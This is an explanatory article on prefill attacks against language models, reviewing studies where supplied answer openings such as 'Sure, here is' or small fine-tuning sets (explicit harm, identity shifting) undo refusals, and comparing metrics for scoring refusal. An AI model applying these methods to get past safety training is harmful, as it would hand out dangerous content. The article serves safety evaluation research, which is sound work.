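# Measuring how well language models refuse when the start of their answer is written for them

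## What happens when someone else writes the start of a model's answer?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. Before releasing a chat model, developers usually train it to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Safety researchers then test the model by sending it a list of harmful requests and counting how often it complies. In one variant of this test, the tester writes the first few words of the answer and the model continues from there. Those words may sound like agreement, such as "Sure, here is", or like the start of a refusal, such as "I cannot". The tester gets two compliance rates for each model, one with the supplied words and one without, but usually wants a single score.

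### Generation with a fixed start

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a request x, the model computes a probability for every token that could open the answer. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the second token, and so on. The probability of a whole answer y is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

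A *prefill* is text that someone places at the start of the model's answer before the model begins to generate. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define it as fixing the first k tokens. The model's first draw is then token k+1, from P(yₖ₊₁ | x, first k tokens fixed). The request and the model's parameters stay the same, but the first k factors of the product no longer matter, however small they were.

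Most uses of prefilled answers are routine. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for programmers, gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the Sun, with the answer prefilled as "The best answer is (". The next token is then almost certain to be a letter.

The consequences are larger for safety, and a toy case in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) shows why. Suppose training has lowered the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but left the probability of everything after it at 1. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the two, which is 0, so the model looks perfectly safe in an ordinary test. If someone else writes that first token, the model gives the rest of the harmful answer with probability 1.

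### Two kinds of prefix

A *compliance prefix* is a prefill that sounds as if the model has agreed to the request. To stay safe, the model has to switch to a refusal partway through its answer, after an opening it would seldom have written on its own.

A *refusal prefix* reads like the start of a refusal. The test is whether the model does the safe thing and keeps refusing until the end of the answer, which is called *refusal completion*. A model could be good at this but bad at recovering from a compliance prefix or, less plausibly, the reverse.

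A safe answer after a refusal prefix is weak evidence that the model has recognised anything harmful. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) includes a baseline in which Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had to start its answers with a fixed refusal. On AdvBench, a common list of harmful requests, 99.0% of the answers counted as safe. The refusal rate on one set of harmless requests also rose, from 10.0% to 29.0%, so some of the effect comes from the opening words regardless of the request.

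### What testers count

A *harmful-request benchmark* is a fixed list of requests that a model should refuse. Qi and colleagues used HEx-PHI, which has 330 requests in 11 categories. Struppek and colleagues' main benchmark, ClearHarm, has 179 requests and focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

A *judge* labels each response safe or unsafe. It can be a person, a word list, a classifier or another language model. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, matched answers against a list of stock refusal phrases. This is cheaper but detects only whether the model refused. Struppek and colleagues used two models built to detect harmful text. For their main results, they counted an attack as successful only if both models rated the response harmful enough.

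The *unsafe rate*, U, is the share of responses to harmful requests that the judge labels unsafe. U₀ is the rate without a prefill, and Uₖ is the rate with a prefill of k tokens. The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests for which, according to the judge, an attack worked. With one attempt per request, the ASR of a prefill equals Uₖ. Qi and colleagues call the unsafe rate the "harmfulness rate" when there is no attack and the ASR when there is one. With several attempts per request, the ASR and the unsafe rate can differ. Struppek and colleagues tried five variants of each type of prefill per request and counted a success if any of them worked, so an ASR means little without the number of attempts.

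For a fair comparison, Uₖ also needs a *matched baseline*, which is a run without prefill that uses the same requests, number of attempts, decoding settings (the rules for choosing tokens, such as how much randomness to allow) and judge as the run with prefill.

Testers often compare a model with other versions of itself. A *base model* is an earlier version that has been trained only to predict text, not yet to follow instructions or refuse. Base models can still refuse some requests. *SafeEvo* (2026) found refusal rates between 15% and 48% on harmful requests in models trained only to predict text. An *uncensored reference* is a version of a model with the refusal behaviour removed. Testers use it to estimate the model's *harmful completion ability*, meaning its ability to produce a coherent and useful harmful answer when it doesn't refuse. If the uncensored version writes only nonsense,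 a low unsafe rate in the ordinary version is little evidence that its safety training works.

### Why the opening words matter so much

Most of this work is based on Qi and colleagues' thesis that safety training is shallow, meaning that it mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. They started by observing that refusals tend to open with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma chat model from Google opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

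Then they gave refusal prefixes to the base models, which had no safety training. "Aligned" in the table means the released chat version.

| Model | U₀, no prefill | Uₖ, range over five refusal prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1–16.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, aligned | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0–14.1% |
| Gemma-7B, aligned | 2.1% | 0% |

When the answer began with a few words of refusal, a base model looked nearly as safe as a safety-trained one. Qi and colleagues suggest that this is because pretraining text already contains many refusals that continue as refusals, so a base model can continue one. Safety training could then take a shortcut by teaching the model to produce the opening words without changing how it continues.

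They tested whether training does take it by measuring how far the aligned and base models differ at each position in an answer. They paired each of the 330 requests with a harmful answer, ran both models on the same text, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions at every token. This measure is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. This fits how the models are trained. People who write example answers do not write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful reply. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalized for answers it wrote itself, so a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the harmful openings where it would need correcting.

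The thesis also covers the *fine-tuning attack*, in which someone undoes a model's refusals by training it further, often on a small set of harmful examples. Qi and colleagues did this to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 examples. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

The evidence so far is mostly correlational, but an intervention by Qi and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They trained the same chat model on answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. When they prefilled five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was 42.1% for the original model and 2.8% for the retrained one. This large difference suggests that the weakness is at least partly related to depth.

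### What later work has changed

Models are still vulnerable to prefills, though the explanation for why has changed. Struppek and colleagues used prefills to get harmful responses from all 50 open models they tested, which came from six providers and included recent models that reason at length before they answer.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason for the shallowness. Once a few tokens of an answer are in place, a base model is already fairly confident about how it continues, whether the answer is a refusal or a harmful reply. Training has little effect on predictions that are already confident, so it mostly changes those for the early tokens. Their proof assumes near-certainty about the later tokens, but the two Llama models they measured were much less certain, so the theorem is best read as an idealisation of a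 real tendency. They also argue that depth is not the full explanation, since a harmful passage placed later in an answer, after a long stretch of refusal, can also lead the model away from refusing.

Kwon found that starting the answer with "Sure, here is" cut the refusal rate from 0.98–1.00 to 0.00–0.05 in three small models. The attack was weaker on two larger models, where the rate fell to 0.24 and 0.15. In the small models, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state) still rated the requests as harmful. Kwon points out that the prefill could not have changed this rating, because the probe reads the state at the end of the request, which the model computes before it reaches the prefill. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) reports that a probe's accuracy drops nearly to chance once a compliance prefix is in place. The two findings can both be true because this second probe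 reads the model's state later, during the answer.

Kwon also added the internal signal that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones back into a 1.5-billion-parameter model while it was answering. This brought refusals back to 42% when the signal was added over the first half of the response, 6% over the second half, and 9% at the very first position alone. Refusal therefore fails over an early stretch of the answer that is longer than a single token. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a compatible finding that the first refusal token typically comes within the first 20 tokens.

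The second result is a bigger problem for reading Uₖ as a safety score. When Kwon stopped a base model from attending to the prefill in the early part of its answer, harmful content fell from 64% to 25%. A base model has no safety training for a prefill to overcome, so much of a prefill's effect seems to come from the ordinary tendency of language models to continue the text in front of them. Uₖ reflects that tendency as well as the strength of the refusal training.

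Safety training can also reach deeper than the first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow, but its method trains the model to assess the request before answering, and the difference from the untrained model spreads across that assessment and peaks near the decision. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a difference from the base model that stays high well past the opening. The first-token evidence comes from Llama-2 and Gemma, models from 2023 and 2024, and a new model may not show the same pattern unless measurement confirms it.

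### Who can prefill

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the start of its answer. The developer has published the model's parameters for download, so the user's own software decides which tokens the model receives. Struppek and colleagues note that such a user can also switch off any outside filter, which leaves the model's own refusals as the main defence.

The provider of a hosted model decides whether users can write the start of its answers, and providers differ. Groq allows it for any text-to-text model on its service (*Assistant Message Prefilling*). DeepSeek has a beta setting that forces an answer to begin with the user's text and also accepts user-written reasoning (*Chat Completions API*). Mistral recommends prefixes for keeping a model to one language or in character, and as a safeguard, but acknowledges that the same method can get answers a model would normally refuse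 (*Prefix Use Cases*).

Anthropic, by contrast, has stopped supporting prefilling in its newer models. It used to promote the technique, writing in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* that "A little prefilling goes a long way!" Claude Mythos Preview, Claude 4.6 and all later models now return an error when given a prefill, according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*. Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepts one if the user turns its reasoning off, but its successor does not, according to the *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*. Outside researchers therefore cannot run these tests on Anthropic's current models through its public interface, and comparisons between models rely heavily on those with open weights.

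### Two rates, one number

Comparisons of how much a prefix affects different models depend on whether a researcher subtracts Uₖ from U₀ or divides Uₖ by U₀. With the prefix "I apologize, but I cannot", the unsafe rate falls from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base Gemma model and from 2.1% to 0% for the aligned one. Subtraction gives falls of 84.4 and 2.1 percentage points, which makes the effect on the base model about forty times as large. Division, which the normalised unsafe rate of Leong and colleagues (2024) uses, gives about 0.01 for the base model and 0 for the aligned one, so the two models look almost the same. For the aligned Llama-2 model, which has an unsafe rate of 0% with and without the prefix, subtraction gives zero and division is undefined.

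## How is the normalised unsafe rate calculated, and what did its first use find?

The normalised unsafe rate (NUR) comes from research on fine-tuning attacks, which undo a chat model's refusals through further training. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked whether two such attacks damage the model in the same way. To answer that, they needed to know which part of the refusal process had failed.

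### Recognising, opening, completing

Leong and colleagues divide a refusal into three stages. First, the model detects that the request is harmful and turns this into an internal signal to refuse. Second, it opens its answer with refusing words such as "Sorry". Third, it completes the refusal without any unsafe content, perhaps giving a reason or suggesting an alternative. They treat the opening as a separate stage because earlier attacks had worked so well by changing it.

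A damaged model that complies with almost every harmful request seldom starts to refuse, so an ordinary test rarely shows whether it would complete a refusal. A refusal prefix avoids this problem by starting the refusal for the model.

This only partly isolates completion. The model still reads the request before the prefix, so damage to recognition can also affect the continuation.

Some later evidence supports protecting the opening and completion of an answer separately. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part defence that a provider applies while a customer fine-tunes a model. One part keeps the model's predictions for the first token close to those of the original model, and the other trains it on whole refusals. Using both worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. This is consistent with the two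 stages being able to fail separately, although two safety measures might also work better than one for more ordinary reasons.

### The experiment

The model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Leong and colleagues chose because its extensive safety training made its refusals reliable. They damaged it in two ways, using ten training examples each time:

- **Explicit harm:** the examples were harmful requests from AdvBench paired with answers that fulfilled them.
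- **Identity shifting:** the examples taught the model to take on a new, obedient identity and to introduce itself that way at the start of its answers.

GPT-4 rated the models' answers to HEx-PHI on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means full compliance with the harmful request. Both attacks raised the average from nearly 1 to about 4.5, and about 75% of the damaged models' answers received a 5. Leong and colleagues then picked checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) on which the two attacks had the most similar scores. This matters later because a ratio compares two models more fairly if they start from about the same unsafe rate.

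For the refusal test itself, the researchers replaced HEx-PHI with shorter, clearer requests in the same risk categories, because many of HEx-PHI's requests run to several sentences with mixed intentions. They wrote 110 new requests, using half to train probes for another part of the study and the other half, about 55, for the refusal test.

For each request, Leong and colleagues sampled five refusals from the undamaged model and cut them off at various lengths, up to 50 tokens, to make the prefixes. The prefixes therefore fitted the requests, and the longer ones contained much more than a bare "I cannot". Five sample prefixes in the appendix, each the first fifth of a full refusal, run from 23 to 35 words, and all have begun to give a reason for refusing. The researchers expected a longer prefix to send a stronger signal to refuse, and the experiment was meant to test this.

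Each damaged model then continued from each prefix. Llama Guard 2, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, labelled the completions. Leong and colleagues repeated the test with a safety system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. They used Llama-2's default, which tells the model to be helpful but avoid harmful content.

### The formula

With U₀ as the unsafe rate without a prefill and Uₖ as the rate with a refusal prefix of k tokens,

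NUR = Uₖ / U₀

Suppose a damaged model gives unsafe answers to 44 of 55 requests with no prefix, so U₀ is 80%. With a refusal prefix, it gives unsafe answers to 22 of the 55, so Uₖ is 40%. The NUR is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5, which means that the prefix halved the unsafe rate. A value of 0 would mean that the model gave no unsafe answers after the prefix. A value of 1 would mean that the prefix did not change the unsafe rate, and a value above 1 would mean that the prefix raised it.

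A low NUR is not evidence that a model can resist prefill attacks. In a compliance-prefix test, the prefix is the attack, and a safe model breaks away from it. In this experiment, the attack is the fine-tuning done before the test. The prefix is a diagnostic that pushes the model towards safety, so a safe model stays with it. A model that always carried on in the spirit of its opening words would have an NUR of 0, the best possible score, but would fail every compliance-prefix test.

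### Counts or rates

Leong and colleagues calculate NUR by dividing the *number* of unsafe responses with refusal prefixes by the *number* without. This equals Uₖ / U₀ only if both runs contain the same number of responses, which may not be true in their design. They sample five refusals for each of 55 requests, giving 275 prefixed answers at each length. If 40% of these are unsafe, as in the example above, that makes 110 unsafe answers. If the run without a prefill has only one answer per request, its 80% unsafe rate gives 44. Dividing 110 by 44 gives 2.5 instead of the correct 0.5, solely because the prefixed run has five times as many answers.

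The remedy is to divide each count by its own total first:

NUR = (unsafe answers with prefix / all answers with prefix) / (unsafe answers without prefix / all answers without prefix)

Counting requests instead of answers doesn't solve the problem if one unsafe answer out of five marks a request as unsafe. The 110 unsafe answers could come from as few as 22 requests or as many as all 55, so the NUR could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.25.

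Leong and colleagues don't state how many answers per request they collected without a prefix, but they probably compared the two conditions on an equal basis. Their values are around 50%. If those were inflated fivefold, the true figure would be about 10%, which would be hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the damaged models struggle to complete a refusal. Still, anyone who reuses the metric should compute it from rates and report both rates.

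### What the damaged models did

Both damaged models often abandoned the refusal, and NUR stayed at around 50% even with prefixes of up to 50 tokens. Leong and colleagues give only this value in their text and show the rest of the result in a graph of NUR against prefix length. The explicit-harm model generally had the lower NUR, so the identity-shifted model was more likely to return to harmful content after a refusal had begun. At least for the longest prefixes, an NUR of about 50% doesn't support the claim in their introduction that the identity-shifted model almost always continues to harmful content whatever the prefix.

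The safety system prompt lowered NUR somewhat for both models. Leong and colleagues call the improvement very limited and conclude that the damage is not easy to repair.

An NUR near 0.5 looks worse when compared with the base version of Llama-2-7B, which never had safety training. The rates that Qi and colleagues measured for that model with short refusal prefixes give an NUR between 0.03 and 0.24. The damaged chat models come from the same family and were given much longer refusals to continue, yet they returned to harmful content more often. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the exact gap means little, but it is large enough to suggest that fine-tuning weakened the models' ordinary tendency to continue a refusal they had started, as well as removing their safety training.

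The identity-shifted model was worse at finishing a refusal than the explicit-harm model, which is also a little surprising given how each model represents harm. The internal signal that marks a request as harmful stayed about as clear as before in the identity-shifted model, but faded in the upper layers of the explicit-harm model. At least in these two models, keeping a clear harm signal did not go with being better at finishing a refusal.

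### Details missing from the original account

The text doesn't give U₀, so readers can't convert an NUR back into an unsafe rate. An NUR of 0.5 means 45% of prefixed answers were unsafe if U₀ was 90%, but 30% if U₀ was 60%. Readers can't use the GPT-4 scores to work out U₀, because those scores come from a different judge and set of requests.

The result for the safety system prompt depends on a choice of denominator that Leong and colleagues don't explain. Suppose the system prompt halves both unsafe rates, from 80% to 40% without a prefix and from 40% to 20% with one. Dividing by the new rate without a prefix (40%) leaves NUR at 0.5, so the system prompt appears useless. Dividing by the old one (80%) lowers NUR to 0.25. So "very limited" could describe a system prompt that does little, or one that makes the model safer in general but no better at completing a refusal.

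It is also unclear whether Llama Guard 2 was given the prefix along with the completion. Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2025) suspect in *No, of Course I Can!* that Llama Guard classifies a whole answer as harmless when it opens with a refusal. If that happened here, the true NUR would be higher than reported.

Leong and colleagues report decoding with a top-p of 0.95, meaning that each token is drawn from the smallest set of likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. They don't report the temperature, which sets how random the draw is, or the maximum length. A short length limit could artificially lower NUR, because an answer that starts with a refusal might end before it reaches any harmful text.

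The label "safe" covers more than refusals. Leong and colleagues count a refusal as complete if the answer contains nothing unsafe, so an answer that becomes nonsense also passes. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned on a few examples, scored refusal and safety separately on 91,090 answers to harmful requests. The two scores disagreed on about 11% of the answers, and in 92% of those cases Llama Guard 3 rated the answer safe although it matched no refusal pattern.

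### Later measurements of the same stage

The name NUR does not seem to have caught on. Later researchers have measured refusal completion, but they report the rates directly.

The closest repeat is by Kazdan and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways. They tested each version on HEx-PHI, both without a prefill and with the opening "I'm sorry I cannot", and GPT-4o judged the answers. The last column is the ratio of their two rates.

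| Fine-tuning data | U₀, no prefill | Uₖ, refusal prefix | NUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 8.7% | 3.67% | 0.42 |
| Overtly harmful examples | 96% | 78% | 0.81 |
| Harmless examples with agreeable openings | 56% | 3% | 0.05 |
| Identity-shifting examples | 73% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Refusals followed by answers | 56% | 65% | 1.16 |

Leong and colleagues found the opposite order for the two attacks. Here the identity-shifted model nearly always kept refusing once a refusal had begun, and the model trained on overt harm usually did not. Kazdan and colleagues used 5,000 training examples, where Leong and colleagues used ten, and they also used a newer model, a different judge and one short prefix. Training on thousands of complete harmful answers could plausibly change how a model writes well past the opening, which would explain the 0.81. The identity-shifting result is harder to explain,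 because the model completed refusals far more reliably than in the earlier experiment, despite having far more training data and a much shorter refusal to continue from.

Chance may also have played a part. The ten-example version of identity shifting is fragile. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) reports that shuffling the attack's examples cut its success rate from 78% to 8%. Leong and colleagues analysed a few checkpoints of one model, so their ranking of the two attacks could easily depend on the particular training runs. The broader finding that fine-tuning can damage refusal completion is more secure because both studies contain clear cases of it.

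The bottom row shows that NUR can exceed 1 in practice. That model had learned to refuse every request and then answer it anyway, so opening with a refusal did not stop it from answering. The top row shows that NUR can mislead when models have very different plain rates. The intact model's NUR is six times that of the identity-shifted model, even though the intact model is safer both with and without the prefix. Its ratio is high only because the denominator, 8.7%, is small. Leong and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing checkpoints with similar harmfulness scores.

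Kazdan and colleagues also use refusal prefixes in a defence, in which the intact model writes the first few tokens of each answer and the fine-tuned model writes the rest. NUR roughly estimates how much harm would get past such a defence if the intact model always opened with a refusal, which it did about 91% of the time. Based on Kazdan and colleagues' figures, the defence should stop most of the harm from the identity-shifted model, but based on Leong and colleagues' figures, about half would get through even if the intact model wrote 50 tokens.

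### Forced refusals and natural ones

A prefilled refusal may not have the same effect as one the model writes itself. The data from Kazdan and colleagues allow a check, because they split the plain unsafe rate into two parts:

U₀ = r × c + (1 − r) × h

Here r is the share of answers that open with a refusal, c is the share of those answers that are harmful, and h is the share of the remaining answers that are harmful. The equation is exact if c and h describe answers that the model opened on its own. Kazdan and colleagues estimated c by prefilling the refusal prefix and h by prefilling a compliance prefix.

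For the identity-shifted model, r was 17.3%, c was 5% and h was 87.3%. The equation predicts a U₀ of 73.1%, close to the measured 73%. For the model trained on harmless examples with agreeable openings, it predicts about 75%, but the measured value was 56%. Forced openings were therefore a good substitute for natural ones only in the first model. Most of the error in the second model must come from the compliance prefix, since only 13% of its answers opened with a refusal. Even so, an NUR measures how a model continues a refusal that someone else began, and the model may continue its own refusals differently.

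Tian and colleagues measured how often a model completes its refusals without any prefill. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model for writing code, on 300 harmful examples about computer security. Then they sorted 110 harmful requests by how likely the model was to open with a refusal. Where that probability was between 0.6 and 0.9, 52 of 68 answers began as refusals and went on to harmful content. Where it was above 0.9, 22 of 32 did. Forcing the opening words is therefore not the only reason a model fails to complete a refusal. This model, which had seen many more harmful examples than the ten that Leong and colleagues used, usually failed to complete its refusals.

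## Should the two rates be divided, subtracted or turned into odds?

Leong and colleagues used a ratio, Uₖ / U₀, to measure how far a refusal prefix lowers a damaged model's unsafe rate. A compliance prefix raises the rate instead, so we need to measure how much of the model's refusal is left. The same ratio is unsuitable for this because it can make a model that has stopped refusing altogether look more robust than one that still refuses. Medical statisticians explained why in the 1950s, and the formula to use instead follows from their explanation.

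### Six ways to combine the rates

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 harmful requests without a prefill and to 80 with a compliance prefix. An uncensored reference model, which doesn't refuse, gives unsafe answers to 90. Then U₀ is 0.2, Uₖ is 0.8, and the reference model's rate, Uᵣ, is 0.9.

| Summary | Formula | Value in the example | Value if the prefix has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
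| Ratio | Uₖ / U₀ | 4 | 1 |
| Difference | Uₖ − U₀ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Share of safe responses lost | (Uₖ − U₀) / (1 − U₀) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Retained refusal | (1 − Uₖ) / (1 − U₀) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | [Uₖ / (1 − Uₖ)] / [U₀ / (1 − U₀)] | 16 | 1 |
| Share of the uncensored rate | Uₖ / Uᵣ | 0.89 | U₀ / Uᵣ |

The share of safe responses lost and retained refusal carry the same information. The model had 80 safe responses before the prefix and 20 after it, so it kept a quarter and lost three quarters. In general,

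1 − (1 − Uₖ) / (1 − U₀) = [(1 − U₀) − (1 − Uₖ)] / (1 − U₀) = (Uₖ − U₀) / (1 − U₀)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An unsafe rate of 80% means four unsafe answers for every safe one, so the odds are 4. At 20% the odds are 0.25, so the odds ratio between the two rates is 4 / 0.25 = 16.

### Three models, several rankings

The table compares three of the six models that Kwon tested with "Sure, here is". Every answer that isn't a refusal counts as unsafe, so U is one minus Kwon's refusal rate.

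| Model | U₀ | Uₖ | Ratio | Difference | Retained refusal | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.37 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 0.63 | 0 | division by zero |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 38 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 155 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.00 | 1.00 | division by zero | 1.00 | 0 | division by zero |

SmolLM2 refused nothing once the prefix was in place, while Qwen2.5-7B still refused about a quarter of the requests, yet the ratio makes SmolLM2 look about fourteen times as sturdy. This happens because Uₖ can't be higher than 1, so the ratio can't be higher than 1 / U₀. For SmolLM2 that limit is 2.7, and its ratio reaches it. The limit is lower for models that comply more often without a prefix, which can make their ratios look better.

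Subtraction ranks the two models in the same misleading order, though the distortion is smaller. A model that starts at a 63% refusal rate can drop by at most 63 percentage points.

Retained refusal avoids the problem. It is 0 for both models that stopped refusing and 0.24 for the one that didn't.

The odds ratio also reverses the order given by the ratio, but the reversal is too fragile to count for much. SmolLM2's odds ratio is undefined because the formula divides by its refusal rate under the prefix, which is zero. As that rate approaches zero, the odds ratio grows without limit, so it seems fair to rank SmolLM2 below Qwen2.5-7B. But if SmolLM2 had refused 2% of requests under the prefix, its odds ratio would have been 83, and it would again have looked sturdier than Qwen2.5-7B.

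### Baselines at or near zero

Phi-3-mini's ratio is undefined because the model refused every request in the plain test. Three of Kwon's six models had this baseline of zero, which is what safety training aims to produce, so the ratio tends to fail on the models trained most thoroughly to refuse.

A standard repair is to add half a count to every cell of the table, as if each model had given half an extra refusal and half an extra non-refusal in each run. With 100 requests, SmolLM2's odds ratio becomes about 340 and Phi-3-mini's about 40,000, although both models complied with everything under the prefix. Most of the size of these ratios comes from the added half count, so they also depend on the number of requests. With the same rates on 1,000 requests, SmolLM2's odds ratio would be about 3,400.

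Small baselines above zero cause nearly as much trouble. Kwon reports that baselines moved by a few percentage points between experiments, because different runs drew different subsets of AdvBench. If Qwen2.5-7B's U₀ had come out at 0.01, its ratio would have been 76. At 0.05 it would have been 15. Retained refusal would have stayed between 0.24 and 0.25 throughout. (How wide the uncertainty on each rate is depends on the number of requests.)

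Retained refusal also has a weakness: when a model rarely refuses without a prefix, one refusal more or less changes the ratio a lot. If a model refuses 4 of 100 requests without a prefix, its retained refusal is 0.5 if it refuses 2 with a prefix and 0.25 if it refuses 1. Retained refusal is therefore a poor choice for heavily damaged models, such as those in the fine-tuning experiments.

### Counting the living or the dead

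In 1958 Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, published "Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor can describe a treatment's effect as the percentage fall in deaths or the percentage rise in survivors, and the two figures often differ greatly. Sheps thought the choice between them should depend on the direction of the effect, while many statisticians saw the difference as a defect of percentages in general.

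Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, explains the argument through two of Sheps's examples. A polio vaccine can help only people who would otherwise have caught polio, so its natural measure is the number of cases prevented divided by the number that would have occurred without it. Smoking can kill only people who would otherwise have lived, so its natural measure is the number of extra deaths divided by the number of people who would have survived without smoking. Each measure is the share of a definite group whose outcome changed. The percentage rise in deaths among smokers is not such a share, because its denominator is the people who would have died anyway, whose outcome smoking could not change.

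Like smoking, a compliance prefix can do damage only in cases that would otherwise have gone well, which here are the requests the model would have handled safely. Sheps's rule therefore gives the share of safe responses lost, (Uₖ − U₀) / (1 − U₀). The ratio Uₖ / U₀ instead divides by the rate of requests that were already getting unsafe answers.

A refusal prefix is like the vaccine because it can help only where the model would otherwise answer unsafely. Sheps's measure is then (U₀ − Uₖ) / U₀, which is one minus the normalised unsafe rate. Leong and colleagues therefore chose the right ratio for their experiment, but using it for compliance prefixes is a mistake.

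Huitfeldt also describes later measures that switch denominators according to the direction of the effect, one of them on a scale from −1 to 1. For prefills, such a score could be (Uₖ − U₀) / (1 − U₀) when the prefix raises the unsafe rate and (Uₖ − U₀) / U₀ when it lowers it. Kazdan and colleagues' identity-shifted model, whose unsafe rate fell from 73% to 5% after a refusal prefix, would score −0.93. Their model that had learned to refuse and then answer anyway went from 56% to 65%, so it would score +0.20. This score is easier to interpret than an NUR of 1.16 because it means the model lost a net fifth of its safe answers.

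### When the prefix works both ways

Sheps's reading depends on an assumption that statisticians call monotonicity. Here it means that the vaccine never gives anyone polio, smoking never saves anyone's life, and a compliance prefix never turns an unsafe answer into a safe one.

The formula measures net change, so it understates the share of safe responses that the prefix overturns if the prefix also makes some unsafe responses safe. Suppose a model handles 60 of 100 requests safely without a prefix. With the prefix, 36 of those 60 responses become unsafe, but 6 of the other 40 become safe, perhaps because the forced opening leads the model to write nonsense. The unsafe rate rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and the formula gives (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.5, although the prefix overturned 36 of the 60 safe responses, or 0.6.

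*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Someone testing a language model can send it the same request with and without the prefix. Kwon's models always chose the most probable next token, so each request had one fixed outcome in each condition. A tester with such data can count how many answers changed from refusal to compliance and how many changed the other way. When a model picks its tokens at random, some answers would change between two identical runs, so the tester needs repeated runs to separate the prefix's effect from chance.

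### Abbott's formula

An entomologist arrived at half of Sheps's rule more than thirty years earlier. W. S. Abbott, who worked at the US Department of Agriculture, wanted to rate insect sprays. Some insects die during a test even if nobody sprays them, so the raw death rate flatters the spray. In 1925 Abbott proposed a correction:

corrected mortality = (treated mortality − control mortality) / (1 − control mortality)

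With unsafe answers in place of dead insects, this is the share of safe responses lost.

The World Health Organization still uses Abbott's formula. Its *Standard operating procedure for testing insecticide susceptibility of adult mosquitoes* (2022) has laboratories expose mosquitoes to an insecticide and later count the dead. If fewer than 5% of the unexposed mosquitoes die, the laboratory leaves the result uncorrected. If 5% to 20% die, it applies the formula. If more than 20% die, it discards the test and starts again.

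The lower threshold also makes sense for prefills. At Qwen2.5-7B's baseline of 2%, the correction only changes 0.76 to 0.755, so Uₖ alone is almost sufficient for a model that nearly always refuses. The upper threshold suits prefills less well. Many deaths among unexposed mosquitoes suggest poor rearing or handling, which a better laboratory could avoid. SmolLM2's baseline of 37% would fail WHO's rule, but it is a property of the model, so repeating the test more carefully would not remove it.

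### Carrying a result to other requests

A good summary should also stay roughly the same when the tester changes the list of requests. Suppose a prefix overturns half of a model's safe responses on any list, and the model's U₀ is 2% on blatantly dangerous requests and 60% on borderline ones.

| | Blatant requests | Borderline requests |
|---|---|---|
| U₀ | 2% | 60% |
| Uₖ | 51% | 80% |
| Ratio | 25.5 | 1.3 |
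| Difference | 49 points | 20 points |
| Odds ratio | 51 | 2.7 |
| Share of safe responses lost | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the share lost is the same in both columns. The example was built to have this pattern, so it doesn't show whether prefixes behave this way.

Huitfeldt gives a condition under which a drug harms the same share of would-be survivors in two groups. This happens if a trait, or "switch", determines whether the drug harms a patient, and the trait is equally common in both groups and unrelated to the patients' risk without the drug. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), which Huitfeldt wrote with co-authors and named after Sheps's paper, uses such causal models to work out when doctors can extrapolate from a trial to patients with a different risk profile. Huitfeldt also tentatively suggests an evolutionary reason to expect such switches in medicine. Our ancestors never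 encountered modern drugs, so traits that matter only in the presence of a drug had no effect on survival and could persist. No comparable argument applies to language models, so we would need evidence that they meet the condition.

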